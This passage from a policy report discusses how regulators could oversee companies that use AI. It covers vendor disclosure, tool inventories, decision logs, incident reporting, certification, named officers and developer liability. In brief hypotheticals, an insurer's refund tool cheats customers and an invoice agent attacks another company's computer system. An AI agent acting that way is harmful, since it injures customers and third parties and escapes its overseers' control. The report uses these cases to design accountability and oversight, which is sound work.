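| Incident reporting | Each company mistakes a shared fault for a rare accident | Low for serious incidents, high if minor ones count | Companies may monitor more, or avoid looking |
| Vendor disclosure | Buyers can't get test results or learn of model changes | Saves buyers work, but burdens small vendors | Almost none |
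| Block or recall notices | Companies keep using a product after others discover a danger | Low if IT can import a ready-made list | Some staff will switch to their phones |
| Certification | Buyers lack the skill to test products | Saves buyers work, but small vendors may not afford it | Little if it covers products, more if it requires staff monitoring |
| Legal protection for reporting | Companies have a reason not to look | Low, apart from legal advice | Less hidden use, but possibly more monitoring |
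| Named responsible officer | Nobody has the authority to stop a harmful use | The owner takes on another job | A frightened officer may ban everything |

Vendor disclosure is probably the best place to start. It doesn't require monitoring employees, and it helps small buyers most because they can't negotiate for information themselves. Voluntary disclosure isn't enough, since more than half of the vendors in the GovAI questionnaires gave no performance results. A rule could require vendors to name the underlying model, report test results and describe the test, and give notice before the model changes. The rule would have to start with the model's developer, because a vendor that rents a model can't pass on information the developer hasn't given it.

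#### Inventories and logs

Regulators could limit AI inventories to tools that affect people's jobs, money or health, and to agents that can change something. An inventory of every chatbot prompt and spreadsheet feature would be expensive and soon out of date. Under the narrower rule, a firm with fifteen employees might use a dozen AI tools but need to list only two.

Companies could keep the inventory themselves and show it to an inspector on request, which is roughly how American regulators handle fish processors' plans. Canadian regulators approve such plans in advance, which Coglianese and Lazer attribute to better funding. Employees should also be able to declare a tool without automatically losing it or facing discipline, because otherwise the inventory will cover only the tools IT already knew about.

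Logging rules should distinguish records of decisions from records of conversations. For the refund tool, an investigator needs the date, the model version, the decision, the reason and the employee who approved it. At 400 complaints a week, the insurer would accumulate about 10,400 records in six months, enough to look for patterns that a single case wouldn't show. It wouldn't have to keep every question its staff asked the office chatbot. Even decision records show how quickly each employee works, so the law should bar employers from using these records to rate staff.

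#### Incident reports and protection for those who make them

Suppose 200 insurers each use the same refund tool on 400 complaints a week, and the tool makes a particular serious mistake in one of every 5,000 cases. Each insurer would have about four such mistakes a year. If staff notice and report only 5% of them, a single insurer would report one about every five years and could reasonably take it for a fluke. A regulator would receive about 42 reports a year from all 200 and could ask the vendor to investigate.

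Incident reporting works only if the report names the model and version, and if the definition of an incident includes more than security breaches. But if every wrong summary counted, small firms would spend their time filling out forms and the regulator would struggle to find the serious cases. A short form would be enough for the first report.

Legal protection should make companies more willing to report problems. Some American states already keep companies' own environmental audits confidential, according to Arlen and Kraakman. For AI, the law could reduce or waive the fine when a company finds a problem, reports it promptly and fixes it. The company should still have to compensate the people it harmed, or the protection would come at their expense. It should also lose the protection if it reports the same problem every year without correcting it.

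Employees need protection as well. *A Public Calling for Private Employees* argues that American law protects whistleblowers best when they help shareholders, for example by reporting securities fraud. An IT worker who reports that the insurer's refund tool is cheating customers hurts shareholders, at least in the short term. That worker may therefore have the least protection when the company also has the least reason to listen.

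#### Certificates and large customers

Certification could spare thousands of buyers from testing the same product. Coglianese and Lazer note that outside auditors can also specialise and free inspectors to concentrate on companies that avoid audits. Their disadvantage is that they want to keep their clients. *Intermediaries Revisited* notes that even the most established certifiers have repeatedly faced accusations of laxity and self-dealing, and cites the credit rating agencies' failures in the 2008 financial crisis.

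Random checks could reduce this problem. Suppose an auditor issues 100 AI certificates a year, and ten are undeserved. If the regulator re-examines ten at random and recognises every undeserved one, it has about a two-in-three chance of catching at least one. An auditor who could lose its licence after a serious finding would have good reason to be stricter.

Regulators could also make large customers inspect their vendors. *The New Gatekeepers* describes how American agencies already require some firms to reserve inspection rights in their contracts and to punish violations by the companies they deal with. A bank could use such rights to inspect an AI vendor that would ignore the same request from a small shop, and the shop would benefit from any improvement. The paper also warns that poorly designed rules would give these firms a great deal of unaccountable power. For example, a bank might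 drop a good vendor for commercial reasons and call it a safety decision.

#### A named officer

If a company names an officer responsible for its use of AI, the regulator has someone to question and employees know where to report problems. The officer needs the authority to stop a use of AI even when the department that wants it objects. In a company of fifteen people, the officer would usually be the owner, who already has that authority but may know little about AI.

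Personal penalties would make the officer take the job more seriously, but they are difficult to design. Kraakman points out that companies with enough money generally insure their managers against liability or promise to cover their costs. The law can forbid this, as it does for some kinds of misconduct, but without that protection the officer may refuse anything with a small chance of going wrong. That could send staff back to unapproved tools, as FinCo's delays apparently did. It would be more sensible to reserve personal penalties for officers who lie to the regulator or knowingly ignore a serious danger.

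### Do duties on users weaken duties on developers?

The main American proposals target the companies that build the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress in December, none of which is yet law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

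The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Placing duties on the organisations that use AI could make such laws work better. Suppose the insurer's invoice agent attacks another company's computer system. A court would have to decide whether the model behaved in a way its developer should have prevented, or whether the insurer gave it reckless instructions. The developer knows how it trained the model, but the insurer may be the only one with a full record of what the agent could access and who approved its actions. Without the insurer's logs, the victim might be unable to prove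 a claim against the developer.

Companies that use AI would also have to help if the government restricted a model after its release. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't delete copies that customers have downloaded. IT departments can remove those copies from company machines if they have an inventory of them and are notified of the restriction. Criminals would keep their copies, so removal can't replace testing a model before release.

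Developers could also use customers' duties as an excuse not to fix faults. Suppose a developer could fix a fault for £100,000, while each of its 1,000 business customers could guard against it by spending £5,000 on tighter permissions. If every customer did so, they would spend £5 million in total, 50 times as much as the developer, and the smaller ones would probably do nothing. A law that let the developer blame any customer who had failed to take precautions would give it less reason to fix the fault.

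The balance is different when the harm depends on how one company uses the product. If an insurer's recruiters start using a marketing tool to rank job applicants, the insurer can find out by asking them, while the developer would have to read its customers' work.

The original FRONTIER Act set requirements that varied with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Rules for companies that use AI could also vary with size, but the number of employees is a poor guide to risk. A recruitment agency with ten staff and an AI ranking tool can affect more applicants than a factory with 2,000 workers and an office chatbot, so the rules should also depend on how many people the AI's decisions affect.

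Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups urged Senate leaders in September to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. The groups argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies choose to disclose. A similar objection applies to any rule that lets a bank or an insurer write its own AI plan and judge its own success. Legislators could require companies that use AI to keep records and limit agents' permissions. They could also state that a customer's mistake does not excuse a developer from repairing a fault it could have fixed for everyone.
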